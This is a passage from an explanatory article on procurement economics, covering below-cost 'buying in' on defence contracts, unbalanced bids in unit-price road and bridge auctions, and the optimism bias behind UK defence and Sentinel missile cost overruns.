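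The break-even chance also depends on when the buyer cancels. If the buyer always cancelled halfway through development, the firm would lose only $100 million, and the break-even chance would fall from one half to one third. But a large overrun makes cancellation more likely, so a firm that has bought in has a reason to avoid disclosing the overrun until the buyer has spent too much to stop easily.

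The buyer can reduce the follow-on profit through dual sourcing, in which the Pentagon qualifies two firms to build the same weapon and has them bid for each year's lot. The lower bidder gets the larger share. Buying in then looks much less attractive, as the last two rows of the table show.

Dual sourcing doesn't necessarily save the buyer money. If competition halves the profit per unit, the two suppliers together make $200 million instead of $400 million, and the buyer saves $200 million on production. But the original firm no longer has a reason to offer $200 million off development. If it bids its full expected cost, the buyer loses on development what it saved on production, and it still has to pay to qualify the second firm. In this example, dual sourcing saves the buyer money only if competition also makes the weapon cheaper to build.

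The developer of a weapon often owns the intellectual property in it, so other firms can't legally or practically make the parts. If the government owns the technical data, such as drawings and software, or has the right to share it, it can invite other firms to bid for spare parts and repairs, and perhaps for production. Production is harder to move because a new firm also needs tooling and experience.

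A team led by Lockheed beat a team that included Harris for one version of the Joint Tactical Radio System, a family of military radios built around common software. The government had already distributed the software architecture to industry, and Harris used it to develop a rival radio with its own money. The Harris radio did less but was available sooner, and the Army and Marines bought it in large numbers. By 2011, according to Dominy and colleagues, it threatened the viability of the system that had won the competition. However, Harris was already an established radio maker, and few firms could develop a rival fighter aircraft with their own money.

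### Low bids as an investment

A low development bid isn't necessarily a trick. Firms in many industries accept early losses to win a profitable market, and if several weapons firms compete for the same franchise, their low bids may give the buyer much of its profit in advance. Suppose two equally efficient firms each see a 75 percent chance of production. The follow-on profit is then worth $300 million on average, so either firm can bid as low as $700 million and still expect to break even. If competition pushes the price that far, the buyer pays $300 million below cost for development and an average of $300 million above cost for production, so on average its total payment equals the cost of the work.

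In a 1989 paper, the economist William Rogerson described production profits as a prize. He argued that the prize gives firms a reason to propose what the Pentagon wants and then to deliver it, because the Pentagon pays the prize out lot by lot and can stop. A firm could recover its loss from ordinary production profits alone. It would then not fit the second half of the official definition of buying in, which requires artificially high prices on the follow-on work.

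Firms invest their own money in winning contracts. Seven teams reportedly spent about $100 million each on proposals for the aircraft that became the F-22. Northrop, which lost in the final round, wrote off $73 million in 1989 and $66 million in 1990. Because this money went into proposals and prototypes, it shows how much a franchise is worth to a bidder, but not that the Pentagon got its development work at a discount. Dominy and colleagues conclude that competition has not been strong enough to push prices down to cost, which suggests that firms keep some of the value of winning.

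The buyer gets the later profit in advance, as a discount on development, only if at least two capable firms want the franchise, the development price is binding (under cost-plus contracts it isn't), and the winner can't raise later prices to cover its loss. If the winner can raise its follow-on profit from $400 million to $600 million once the buyer has no alternative, and its rivals did not expect this, the discount was too small.

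Even a real discount can mislead a government deciding whether to start a programme. If officials take $800 million as the cost of development and don't expect to pay more for production, they may choose this weapon over one that is cheaper in total. The investment argument works only if the buyer compares the total costs of programmes.

In case studies of satellite programmes, Dominy and colleagues found that competitors tended to propose radical innovations and optimistic schedules that proved unachievable. The Pentagon usually buys only a few satellites and puts development and production in a single contract, so there is no long production run to recover a loss from. If the production franchise were the main cause of optimistic bids, satellite bids should be more realistic. Satellite contracts usually reimburse costs, so the bidders had little to lose by being optimistic. The evidence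 comes from a handful of programmes, but it suggests that a buyer can get unrealistic bids without offering any follow-on work.

### Do competed contracts overrun more?

A firm with no rival has no reason to bid below cost. If buying in is common, development contracts awarded by competition should therefore overrun their starting price by more than those awarded without competition. A test could compare overruns in the two groups, measured from the contract price and excluding the cost of changes the buyer ordered.

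Hardly anyone can properly test whether competition makes bids for major American weapons less honest, because the Pentagon has awarded very few of their development contracts without competition. It is also slow and difficult to separate the cost of the original work from the cost of later changes. Dominy and colleagues raise both problems in discussing the common belief that competition makes development cheaper, for which they find "virtually no direct evidence".

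Overall figures on cost growth are weak evidence of buying in. A RAND study of 46 weapons programmes completed between 1970 and 2000 found that total costs exceeded initial estimates by an average of 46 percent, according to Gansler and colleagues. That average doesn't separate competed contracts from others, and it measures growth from programme estimates instead of bids.

A comparison of competed and uncompeted contracts would be hard to interpret even with enough contracts. The Pentagon tends to skip competition when only one firm can do the work, so the two groups would contain different kinds of project. The winner's curse would also make competed contracts overrun more, even if every bidder were honest. A more informative test would be whether, among competed contracts, firms bid lower relative to the eventual cost of the same work when they expect a long production run with no second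 supplier. The break-even calculation predicts that they should, at least when the development price is fixed.

### What the regulation asks of buyers

The Federal Acquisition Regulation puts buying in under "Other Improper Business Practices" but doesn't forbid it. The next section of the same subpart covers kickbacks from subcontractors, for which the law provides criminal and civil penalties. For buying in, the regulation instead gives instructions to the contracting officer, the official who awards and manages the contract.

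The contracting officer must make sure that the contractor doesn't recover its loss through the pricing of change orders, or of follow-on contracts that are subject to cost analysis. The officer can refuse to pay $18 million for a change that should cost $10 million without proving that the firm bid low on purpose, but it is hard to know what a change should cost. Cost analysis also does little to limit the extra profit that a contractor makes by cutting its production costs between negotiations, so a firm can still recover a loss without overcharging in a way the officer is likely to catch.

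Under the regulation, the government should also get a price at the outset for as much of the programme as is practical. It can ask for one price for the total quantity under a multiyear contract, or for priced options, which let it buy more units later at a price agreed now. If the government compares bids on the total, a firm gains nothing by moving $200 million from its development price to its production price.

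Pricing everything at the outset works well only if firms can predict production costs. In the 1960s the Air Force tried an extreme version, total package procurement, which put development, production and as much support as feasible into one contract with prices fixed at the start. This closed off overpriced follow-on work, but Gansler and colleagues write that contractors still chronically underbid because they based their estimates on overly optimistic views of the technology.

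An outright ban on below-cost bids would be hard to enforce, because the government would have to prove what a firm privately expected to spend, and the firm could point to any optimistic internal estimate. A ban would also stop firms from offering the buyer a genuine discount, for example to keep a factory busy. If the firm never recovers its loss and still does the work properly, the buyer comes out ahead. The regulation is aimed at the other cases, and warns that buying in may reduce competition or lead to poor performance.

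These rules date from September 1983, and their text in a 2002 volume of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is almost identical to the current text. They have so far survived the rewrite that President Trump ordered in April 2025 to remove rules that are neither required by statute nor essential to sound procurement. The model text in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* keeps both the definition and the instructions nearly word for word. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, adopted that text from 3 November 2025 (Koses, 2025, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 3*).

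The government proposed making the rewrite permanent on 23 June 2026. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the changes to this part as mostly stylistic, and Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process* does not list buying in among the deletions. But the supporting advice is now weaker because, according to PubKGroup, the rewrite moved best practices for options and multiyear contracts out of the regulation and into a separate guide. Under the June proposal, the government would also periodically ask the public whether provisions not required by statute or executive order should expire. Koses's list of the statutes behind this part of the regulation, which he says may be incomplete, includes none on buying in, so the 1983 rules could come up for review.

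## Unbalanced bids and change orders in construction

A road builder can often use the bid itself to set up later profit, although it can't count on twenty years of follow-on orders. Massachusetts and about 40 other American states buy road and bridge work through unit-price auctions, also called scaling auctions, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*. The buyer's engineers list every item the job needs, such as excavation or paving, and estimate the quantity of each. Each bidder names a price per unit for every item. The buyer multiplies these prices by the estimated quantities and picks the bid with the lowest total, but then pays for the quantities the contractor actually uses.

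Suppose the buyer estimates that a road needs 1,000 units of excavation and 1,000 units of paving. Excavation costs any firm 50 a unit and paving 100. One bidder has studied the ground and correctly expects 2,000 units of excavation. If it bids at cost, its bid totals 150,000 and the buyer eventually pays it 200,000, the actual cost of the work. If it instead bids 100 for excavation and 45 for paving, its bid falls to 145,000, which beats a rival who bids at cost, but the buyer eventually pays it 245,000.

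The second bid is unbalanced, or skewed. The firm has raised its price on one item and lowered it on another while keeping the total competitive. The firm's gain depends on how much excavation the job turns out to need.

| Price of excavation / paving | Total that decides the award | Profit at 500 units of excavation | Profit at 1,000 units | Profit at 2,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 100 | 150,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
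| 100 / 45 | 145,000 | −30,000 | −5,000 | 45,000 |
| 145 / 0 | 145,000 | −52,500 | −5,000 | 90,000 |

If a firm moves one dollar of its total from item B to item A, its final payment changes by

**(actual A ÷ estimated A) − (actual B ÷ estimated B)**

In the example, this difference is 2 − 1, so each dollar the firm moves from paving to excavation earns it an extra dollar. A firm that cared only about its average profit would put its entire bid on the item with the highest expected ratio and bid nothing for the rest, as in the last row.

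The cost to the buyer depends mainly on how many bidders have noticed the error. If they all know the job needs 2,000 units of excavation, they will undercut each other until the winner bids 100 for excavation and nothing for paving. The winning bid then totals 100,000 and the buyer pays 200,000, which is only what the work cost.

If only one firm has noticed, it keeps the gain, and it may not be the cheapest builder. A firm with costs of 60 and 120 would spend 240,000 on this road, but it could bid 145 and 0, beat the firm that would have done the work for 200,000, and collect 290,000.

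### Whether bidders foresee the errors

Some of the clearest evidence comes from timber auctions. Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, studied 697 sales in Oregon and Washington between 1976 and 1990. Bidders in these sales offer the government a price per unit for each species. The bid with the highest total, based on the Forest Service's volume estimates, wins, but the winner pays its unit prices only on the timber it cuts. A bidder therefore gains by putting its high price on a species whose volume the Forest Service has overestimated.

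The winning bids were skewed in the profitable direction in 58 percent of the sales, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected by chance. The winners did much better in the 480 sales where the Forest Service had noticeably misjudged the mix of species. In those sales, 233 winners skewed strongly in the profitable direction and 138 strongly in the unprofitable one. In the other 217 sales, where the official estimate was nearly exact, 87 skewed strongly in the profitable direction and 82 strongly in the unprofitable one.

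A logger could also produce this pattern after winning, by destroying low-quality trees of the species it had priced high. Athey and Levin doubt that this explains much, because the runner-up, who did not log the tract, skewed its bid in the right direction just as often as the winner.

Competition returned most of the gain to the government. When the official estimate of the mix was off by another five percentage points, the gap between what the winner bid and what it paid widened by about $4 per thousand board feet of timber, on an average bid of $125. But the winning bid rose by $3.22, so the government lost only about $0.76, which Athey and Levin could not distinguish from zero. A more elaborate model in their working paper gave a similar loss that was statistically significant. These were mostly well-attended open auctions, in which bidders could learn from each other's offers. Construction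 firms submit sealed bids, so a firm that has spotted an error is less likely to reveal it to its rivals.

In Vermont, contractors seem to have kept more of the gain. Jung, Lamarche and colleagues (2019) examined 846 bids on 312 state construction projects between 2004 and 2009. They estimated that the median markup over cost was 10 to 17 percent higher on items whose quantities later increased, while bidders lowered their markups on items that did not change. *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation* (Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2016), an earlier draft of the paper, shows how bidders could have predicted which items would change. The state renegotiated concrete 30 percent of the time but never renegotiated the removal of structures, so contractors who remembered past projects could guess which estimates were unreliable. Vermont also averaged only 3.3 bidders per contract, which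 may have put less pressure on contractors to pass the gain back to the state.

The effect was much smaller in California. In a 2006 draft of their paving study, which covered 414 contracts, Bajari and colleagues found that an item that overran its estimate by 10 percent had a unit price only about a quarter of one percent higher. They think contractors limit how much they skew their bids because the state can reject a badly skewed bid or renegotiate the price of an item that overruns.

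In *Scaling Auctions as Insurance*, Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023) studied bridge projects in Massachusetts, 440 of them according to Murray (2023), and found that bidders charged more for items that later overran. The five lowest bidders all tended to do this, and the winner did it most. Yet hardly anyone bid close to zero on the other items, although the state had never imposed a significant penalty for doing so. Since bidders had little reason to fear rejection, Bolotnyy and Vasserman attribute this restraint to fear of losing money.

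### Skewing as insurance

The contractor who bids 145 for excavation and nothing for paving makes 90,000 if it is right about how much excavation the job needs. If the job needs only 500 units, it loses 52,500, which could ruin a small firm. A cautious contractor will therefore skew its bid less than would maximize its expected profit. In Massachusetts, bidders put less of their revenue on items whose quantities were hard to predict. Vasserman told Murray that contractors "behave like asset managers".

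A firm may also skew its bid out of caution. Suppose it has to recover 30,000 of overheads, and everyone agrees that the job will need 1,000 units of paving and between 500 and 1,500 units of excavation. If the firm adds 30 per unit to its excavation price, it will recover between 15,000 and 45,000. If it adds 30 per unit to its paving price, it will recover exactly 30,000. The second bid looks unbalanced even though the firm has no secret knowledge and expects no overrun. The buyer benefits too, since a firm that faces less risk can bid lower.

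Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora (2024), in *Optimal Scaling Auctions*, show that this kind of hedging can produce skewed bids even when the buyer and the bidders have the same information, and they conclude that buyers should allow skewing. Their argument makes a single odd price weaker evidence of a bidder's intentions. But hedging alone does not explain why contractors in both Vermont and Massachusetts bid higher prices on the items that later overran. Those contractors were probably both hedging and exploiting errors.

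Skewed bids are limited evidence of low-balling. A firm that bids 145,000 and expects to be paid 245,000 has deliberately understated the price of the job, but it has not necessarily bid below its costs. If its rivals have spotted the same error, it may not make an unusual profit either.

### What lump-sum bids would cost

A buyer can eliminate skewing by asking for one price for the whole job and paying that price whatever quantities the contractor uses. If contractors didn't mind risk, the buyer would expect to pay the same either way. In the road example, well-informed firms competing on a lump sum would bid 200,000, the same amount the buyer ends up paying under unit prices.

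Contractors dislike risk and charge more to take it on. Bolotnyy and Vasserman used their estimates of each firm's costs and risk aversion to simulate other ways of contracting for bridge work in Massachusetts.

| Simulated format | Change in the state's cost for the median auction |
|---|---|
| Lump sum, with the same firms bidding | +96% |
| Lump sum, with firms free to stay out | +42% |
| Lump sum with later renegotiation, bargaining power split 2:1 | +14% |
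| Lump sum with later renegotiation, equal bargaining power | +8.5% |

The increase falls from 96 to 42 percent because the weakest bidders drop out. The least competitive firm still willing to bid for a lump sum is 20 percent more cost-efficient and 28 percent less risk-averse than the least competitive firm willing to bid under unit prices.

These figures come from a model that assumes the contractor can't influence the quantities used. If the contractor can, a lump sum has an advantage, because the contractor isn't paid more for using more. Bolotnyy and Vasserman therefore also tested the opposite assumption, that contractors had deliberately caused every profitable overrun in the data. Lump sums were still substantially more expensive, although the extra cost was about 30 percent smaller. The result applies best to standardised work that the buyer supervises closely, as Massachusetts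 does by requiring a manager on site to approve any change.

Lump sums may suit other kinds of construction better. Boston's transit authority moved from unit prices to lump sums in the mid-2000s. State officials told Bolotnyy and Vasserman, for a 2019 draft of their paper, that a major reason was that subway construction is hard to specify in advance. When the buyer can't say what the job needs, the contractor has more influence over the quantities. Florida, by contrast, recommends lump sums for simple jobs such as pavements and fencing, and unit prices for work below ground or on movable bridges.

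Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora derive that unit prices are cheaper for the buyer when the costs that vary with quantity are large relative to the firm's fixed costs, and that lump sums are cheaper when they are small. This roughly fits Florida's practice. The rule holds because a contractor paid a lump sum bears the risk on the full cost of every unexpected unit, while under unit prices the buyer pays for each unit and the contractor risks only its markup.

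They also prove that the buyer should score bids using its honest expectation of each quantity, rather than giving extra weight to the riskiest items to force their prices down. When the weights match the expected quantities, a bidder's total equals what the buyer expects to pay, so a bidder who looks for the lowest total that still covers its risk also minimises the buyer's expected bill. In the road example, a buyer who correctly expected 2,000 units of excavation would score the at-cost bid at 200,000 and the bid of 100 and 45 at 245,000, so the skewed bid would lose.

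Their preferred format adds a line to the unit-price bid where the firm can ask for a fixed payment. The firm in the overhead example could put its 30,000 there instead of hiding it in the price of paving. In their model, this costs the buyer less than pure unit prices or a pure lump sum. Bolotnyy and Vasserman simulated a different format, renegotiated lump sums, which cost more than unit prices. The proof assumes that all firms have the same unit costs and differ only in their fixed costs. This is a strong assumption, because firms may haul asphalt from different distances.

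### When the plans change

Unit prices cover only the items on the buyer's list, so if the contractor finds rotten beams that nobody listed, the two sides must agree on a change order. Of the Vermont projects with change orders, 87 percent involved new items and 72 percent involved larger quantities of existing ones. According to slides that Bolotnyy and Vasserman presented in 2022, extra work orders on the Massachusetts bridges averaged about $299,000 a project, or 11 percent of the average estimated value.

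Bajari and colleagues found that contractors in California bid higher on jobs that later involved more extra work. In the 2006 draft of their paper, bids rose by $1.20 for each dollar of extra work that the state later paid for. If contractors generally expected to profit from this work, they would bid lower on jobs where they expected more of it. Bajari and colleagues attribute the higher bids to the adaptation costs of disruption and haggling. In the published version, they found that these costs were far larger than the markups that firms earned from market power and private information.

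One of the researchers had seen such costs while working on a road crew as a student. The crew was laying hot asphalt over an old concrete highway whose cracks had been filled with latex, and the heated latex began to burst through the new surface. Labourers had to remove it from thousands of cracks, mostly with hand tools, while trucks waited up to an hour to unload. The contractor wanted to use more machines, but the state's engineers insisted on handwork, and the two sides then had to negotiate at length over who would pay.

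Jobs that need many changes may simply be harder, so firms would bid more for them anyway. Bajari and colleagues addressed this by using the fact that some state engineers order more changes than others, and that bidders usually know which engineer will supervise. This helps as long as the state doesn't give its hardest jobs to particular engineers.

The adaptation cost per dollar of extra work is uncertain. The draft estimates it at $2.20, on the assumption that a firm expecting an extra dollar would otherwise have cut its bid by a dollar. But the firm also has to do the extra work. If that work costs the full dollar, the firm has no profit to give up, and the implied adaptation cost is $1.20. Bajari and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the direct cost of extra work. In their 2016 draft, Jung and colleagues looked for adaptation costs in Vermont and found none large enough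 to detect at the level of whole projects.

Even so, the California bids are evidence that paving firms do not routinely bid low and recover the money through change orders, although some firms may do so on some jobs.

### Rules against unbalanced bids

Many buyers reserve the right to reject a bid that is materially unbalanced. Contractors believe that California uses this right. The state passed over the lowest bidder on about 4 percent of the contracts studied in the 2006 draft, and industry sources thought unbalanced bids were the most likely reason. Massachusetts has the same right but had never successfully enforced it by 2019, although most bids met the condition for rejection. A 2017 proposal to require a minimum price for each item failed after bidders protested.

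Bolotnyy and Vasserman estimated in their 2022 slides that a minimum of 25 percent of the market price would save the state about 3.2 percent. Such a rule would block only extreme bids. In the road example, it would prohibit a price of zero for paving but allow a price of 45, which is enough for the bidder to make 45,000 from the buyer's mistake. A higher minimum would block more of these bids, but it would also stop firms from hedging.

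Strict enforcement can also leave the buyer with few bids to choose from. The law firm Hinckley Allen describes a protest over a Massachusetts bridge repair in which the lowest bidder bid $794,040, including $234,000 for mobilization, the cost of getting crews and equipment to the site. The state capped mobilization at 3 percent. The third-lowest bidder demanded that the state reject the two lower bids as unbalanced, but it had exceeded the cap too. If the state had applied the cap to everyone, it would have lost its three lowest bids. A high mobilization price is also hard to interpret, because the firm may want its money early or may be putting its overheads on an item whose quantity can't change.

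Better quantity estimates address the source of the problem, but they are less valuable than they appear. In the Massachusetts simulations, removing all uncertainty about quantities cut the state's cost by 14.5 percent for the median auction if bidders' predictions stayed the same. But some of bidders' prediction mistakes save the state money. When the simulated bidders knew the exact quantities, they no longer made those mistakes, and the state's cost rose by nearly 2 percent. The buyer can avoid this increase by also scoring bids on the exact quantities, because the scored total then equals the payment. To do so, it would have to learn about its errors before the tender, and a bidder who has found one has an incentive not to report it.

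California also limits the gain after the award. If an item's quantity differs from the estimate by 25 percent or more, either side can reopen the item's price. If the buyer in the road example paid only 50 for each unit of excavation beyond 1,250, the firm that bid 100 and 45 would receive 207,500 instead of 245,000, and its profit would fall from 45,000 to 7,500.

This works well against large errors but misses smaller ones, and a firm can spread its skewing over many items that each stay below the threshold. Reopening a price also means more haggling. In the 2006 draft, bidders raised their prices by $3.80 for each dollar that the state later took back in such negotiations. If that figure is even roughly right, a buyer that often takes money back will pay more for its roads.

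## Why buyers accept optimistic bids

Experienced buyers have seen enough overruns to be suspicious of low bids. They often accept them anyway because the people who decide on the buyer's behalf also gain from a low figure.

People in British defence call this the conspiracy of optimism, though it requires no secret agreement. If a new ship looks cheap, the service that wants it is more likely to get it, budget officials can fit more into their plans, and the shipbuilder gets the work. The real cost emerges years later, when most of these people have changed jobs, and taxpayers or other programmes pay it. According to a UK Parliament hearing transcript, the defence commentator Francis Tusa called the conspiracy of optimism arguably the single biggest problem in troubled defence programmes, and said that people inside a failing programme tend not to report that it is in trouble.

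### An over-full equipment programme

*Review of Acquisition for the Secretary of State for Defence* (Gray, 2009) describes why the armed services favour low estimates when the Ministry of Defence buys equipment. The army, navy and air force compete for one budget, and each can always use more money. A service that states the true cost of a project risks a refusal. It does better to start with a low estimate and deal with the cost growth later, because the ministry rarely cancels projects. It had cancelled fewer than 5 percent of the 165 projects active since 2004.

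Gray describes this as a problem in game theory. For example, suppose the army and navy share a budget of 100. Each can propose equipment that costs 50, or propose equipment that costs 100 and say it costs 50. If the true total exceeds 100, the ministry slows all the projects and divides the budget in proportion to their true costs, and a tenth of the money goes on the overheads of delay. The table shows the value of the equipment each service ends up with.

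| | Navy is honest | Navy understates |
|---|---|---|
| Army is honest | Army 50, navy 50 | Army 30, navy 60 |
| Army understates | Army 60, navy 30 | Army 45, navy 45 |

The army and the navy each get more by understating costs, whatever the other does. Both therefore understate, and each ends up with 45 when it could have had 50. Gray argues that a bigger budget wouldn't solve this, because the services would fill it with new projects whose costs were also understated.

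The ministry had created a joint body to restrain the services, but its officers came from the services and depended on them for promotion. A three-star officer led the body, and senior officers with a combined 25 stars, by Gray's count, could oppose him. In four years the ministry's long-term equipment plan grew by 66 percent, to £235 billion.

Officials called the usual technique "entry-ism". A sponsor could get a project into the plan with an unrealistically low cost or a simplified design that it intended to upgrade later. Companies also preferred unrealistic figures until the ministry needed a firm price. The 2009 review attributes the problem to incentives and describes the people involved as principled. In the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Defence Equipment and Support* (2023), Gray spoke more bluntly of "deliberately under-costing" programmes to get them started.

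### How late, how costly, and what delay adds

The ministry approved each large project at "Initial Gate", before assessing designs, and again at "Main Gate", before full development and manufacture. Gray measured growth from the first forecast, which is 100 in the table.

| | Initial Gate forecast | Main Gate forecast | Latest forecast or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until in service | 100 | 154 | 181 |
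| Cost per unit, adjusted for capability | 100 | 127 | 142 |

On average, projects ran about 80 percent (nearly five years) late and 40 percent (about £300 million) over cost. Roughly two thirds of the growth came before Main Gate, so change orders during manufacture can't have caused that part. Sponsors who understated costs to get into the plan would produce this pattern, but so would engineers who learned more as they worked on the design.

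The headline figures also combine different samples of projects. Gray could track schedules from start to finish for only 23 projects, which overran by an average of 49 percent, and costs for only 15, which overran by an average of 33 percent. He warns that these samples are small, but 49 percent is far enough below the headline schedule overrun of 80 percent to make the headline figure doubtful.

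An over-full programme also creates delay. Each April the ministry's procurement arm had about 10 percent more planned work than it could pay for, and then asked contractors to slow down. A contractor that works more slowly still has to pay its managers and keep its site open. Because the ministry was asking for the change, it had little bargaining power, and Gray says firms used this to revisit prices they disliked and to hide their own mistakes. The ministry's budget problem therefore gave contractors the change orders they needed to recover their losses on low bids.

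Across 29 projects, each month of delay was associated with a cost increase of about 0.5 percent of the approved cost (95 percent range 0.3 to 0.7 percent). Gray applied this rate to £70 billion of approved projects that were slipping by 2.5 months a year, and estimated the extra cost at £0.5 billion to £1.2 billion a year. Other costs, such as keeping old equipment running, brought the total to £0.9 billion to £2.2 billion.

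This correlation doesn't show that delay causes all of the extra cost, because a technical failure can make a project both late and expensive. Gray's breakdown by size is a reason for caution. After Main Gate, projects worth less than £400 million slipped by about 16 percent on average, but their average unit cost hardly changed. (The cost figure rests on only 22 projects.)

In 2008, for example, the ministry signed a £3.7 billion contract to build two aircraft carriers, and less than six months later it slowed the work by two years to save cash. Gray told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that this decision alone added £1.5 billion. That is 41 percent of the contract's value, compared with the 12 percent that a two-year delay would have added at the average rate.

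### Parliament and the auditors, 2023–2026

In April 2023 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, accused the Ministry of Defence of "optimism bias" and called its procurement system broken. According to Army Technology, the ministry's ten-year equipment plan assumed £30.4 billion of cost reductions, but the ministry had no plans yet for £5 billion of them. The plan showed a £2.6 billion deficit over its first seven years, offset by a £5.2 billion surplus in the last three. That July, the House of Commons Defence Committee also used the word "broken" in *It is broke — and it’s time to fix it* (2023).

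James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, said that the ministry did not recognise the claim that the system was broken. He said most programmes were on or ahead of time and budget. According to Army Technology, he also called the committee's claim that the plan ignored the lessons of Ukraine "unsubstantiated". Even if he is right about most programmes, a few very large ones that are late or over budget can account for most of the money. A programme can also be on budget because the ministry raised its budget before final approval.

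By that December the ministry's forecast costs were £305.5 billion against a budget of £288.6 billion, according to Shephard Media's *UK watchdog reveals $22 billion hole in military equipment plan*. The £16.9 billion gap was the largest in any plan since 2012, Army Technology's *Optimism bias allegation amid £16.9bn deficit in UK military spending plans* reported. Once the gap was published, officials were no longer hiding it, but the ministry had already told Parliament that it would not publish its usual full report that year, according to the National Audit Office's *The Equipment Plan 2023–2033* (2023). The ministry published no new plan until June 2026.

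The next plan was late because its costs turned out to be much higher than the ministry had thought. In June 2025 the ministry forecast a gap of £1.4 billion between its commitments and its budget. By November, after a bottom-up review of its costs, it had agreed with the Treasury and the Cabinet Office that the gap was £28.8 billion for the years to 2029–30, according to the National Audit Office's *£298bn defence plan lays foundations for SDR delivery, but cost pressures remain*. Only the prime minister and the chancellor could settle it. They found more money and the ministry cut spending on equipment, housing and training, reducing the gap to £1.2 billion.

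LBC's *Military will struggle to meet defence investment goals, spending watchdog warns* quoted the chairman of the Public Accounts Committee, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, calling this "a serious failure to accurately estimate costs". By then the ministry itself was describing the programme it had inherited as "overcommitted and underfunded", according to Bangla Mirror's *Delays to defence investment plan have damaged UK’s credibility, say MPs* (2026), though a government has its own reasons for saying this about its predecessor. The £28.8 billion shows that a department could misjudge its existing commitments by £27 billion until it costed them in detail. However, it covers much more than equipment contracts, and it doesn't show that anyone chose a low figure on purpose.

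### An American case: the Sentinel missile

Sentinel is meant to replace the US Air Force's 50-year-old Minuteman III nuclear missile. The Pentagon approved full development in September 2020. By January 2024 the expected cost had grown so much that the law required a review. In July 2024 the review put the cost at $140.9 billion (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*), an increase of 81 percent (Breaking Defense, 2025). The GAO figure quoted earlier was lower. The Pentagon decided Sentinel was too important to cancel. It withdrew the 2020 approval, along with the cost and schedule baselines, and told the Air Force to restructure the programme (GAO, *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities*, 2026).

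The government, not a bidder, produced the low estimate. According to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said in September 2026 that the restructuring began with a hard conversation about the size of the launch control complexes, where there had been "a lot of unknowns". The Air Force was evidently still settling basic questions about the buildings years after development began. That makes the 2020 estimate look optimistic, but it doesn't show that anyone privately expected a higher cost.

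New cost figures were still not ready in September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. The Air Force was planning a first flight for June 2027, and Defense Daily reported that the Pentagon might approve full development again in December. Work had continued for more than two years after the Pentagon withdrew the baselines.

### Why the buyer rarely stops

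Lucia Retter of the research institute RAND Europe told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that large defence programmes are easy to start and difficult to stop. She partly blamed the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because of money already spent. But a buyer can also continue a programme without making any mistake.

Suppose a weapon is worth 150 to the buyer and will really cost 200. The buyer would reject it at an honest estimate, so its sponsor says it will cost 120. If the buyer learns the real cost after spending 80, finishing will cost another 120 for something worth 150, so the buyer should carry on and ends up paying 200. Cancelling makes sense only if the buyer learns the real cost before spending 50. The buyer's own project staff therefore have the same reason as the contractor to keep quiet about the real cost early on.

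Officials also leave before the results are known. Gray wanted project leaders to stay for at least four years, which would have been an improvement. But the ten biggest projects were forecast to take an average of 16.4 years from first approval to service, so even with four-year terms a project would have had about four leaders.

A buyer can gain from a vague design even when it pays the whole bill itself and nobody is deceived. In a 2007 model by the economist Juan-José Ganuza, different designs suit different firms. A precise specification favours one firm, which can then charge almost as much as the job would cost its rival. The firms are more alike when the specification is vague, so they compete harder.

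For example, one builder can build a steel hospital for 100 and a concrete one for 120, and its rival has the opposite costs. If the buyer specifies steel, the first builder can win with a bid just under 120. If the buyer leaves the choice open and the two designs are equally likely, both builders expect a cost of 110, and competition pushes their bids down to 110. Changes after award might then add 6, for a total of 116. That is an overrun of about 5 percent on the winning bid, but the buyer still pays about 4 less than if it had specified steel, even though the hospital costs more to build on average. If the changes added more than 10, the buyer would have paid less by specifying steel.

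In Bajari and Tadelis's model, the buyer leaves the design incomplete for a different reason, to save the cost of designing. The buyer in both models expects to pay for changes, so an overrun on the winning bid is not by itself evidence that the buyer was careless or dishonest. In the conspiracy of optimism, by contrast, the people who accept the low figure are spending somebody else's money.

### What would count against this account

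If buyers' incentives cause much of the overrun, it should shrink when those incentives weaken. Gray says it did. In 2010 the government cut the equipment programme to fit its budget, and he told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that there was no cost growth from then until 2015. A defence review then added at least £20 billion of equipment, to be paid for with savings that never came, and by 2023 he thought the ministry was back where it had started. Gray was in charge of buying the equipment in the years he says had no cost growth, so he is judging his own work.

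Urgent purchases for Afghanistan are another possible test. They were broadly on time and on budget, according to Gray, and the need for speed left little opportunity to manipulate estimates. But the ministry was mostly buying existing products, which are much easier to price than a new submarine.

The strongest evidence against the incentive explanation would be equally large overruns among buyers who have plenty of money, have nobody to persuade and cannot pass on the bill, such as a private owner building an unusual factory with its own cash. Novelty and the winner's curse would then be enough to explain most overruns. The size breakdown in the 2009 review gives this slight support. Smaller projects also had to compete for approval, but on average only projects above £400 million grew more expensive after Main Gate, which suggests that complexity matters as well as incentives.

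### Rules that the buyer has to enforce

Many remedies for low bids rely on the buyer to apply them, and a buyer that prefers the low number has little reason to. Gray found that the ministry sometimes had independent cost estimates but didn't use them in its plans. Planners also left out some costs that the ministry had already contracted to pay, hoping to avoid them. More accurate estimates wouldn't have helped much in these cases. In the Sentinel case, the law required a review, but the Pentagon reviewed its own programme and decided to continue it.

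Gray therefore proposed giving the ministry's top civil servant a legal duty to keep the equipment plan affordable, with outside accountants auditing the plan. An official who faced penalties for an unaffordable plan could refuse a service chief's low estimate and blame the law. In 2023 he told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that France has a similar system, in which parliament sets a long-term equipment budget by law and the procurement chief can make the services keep to it. But his review had found that France faced almost identical problems with late and expensive equipment, so a budget set by law may not be enough.

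## Independent estimates and forecasts from past projects

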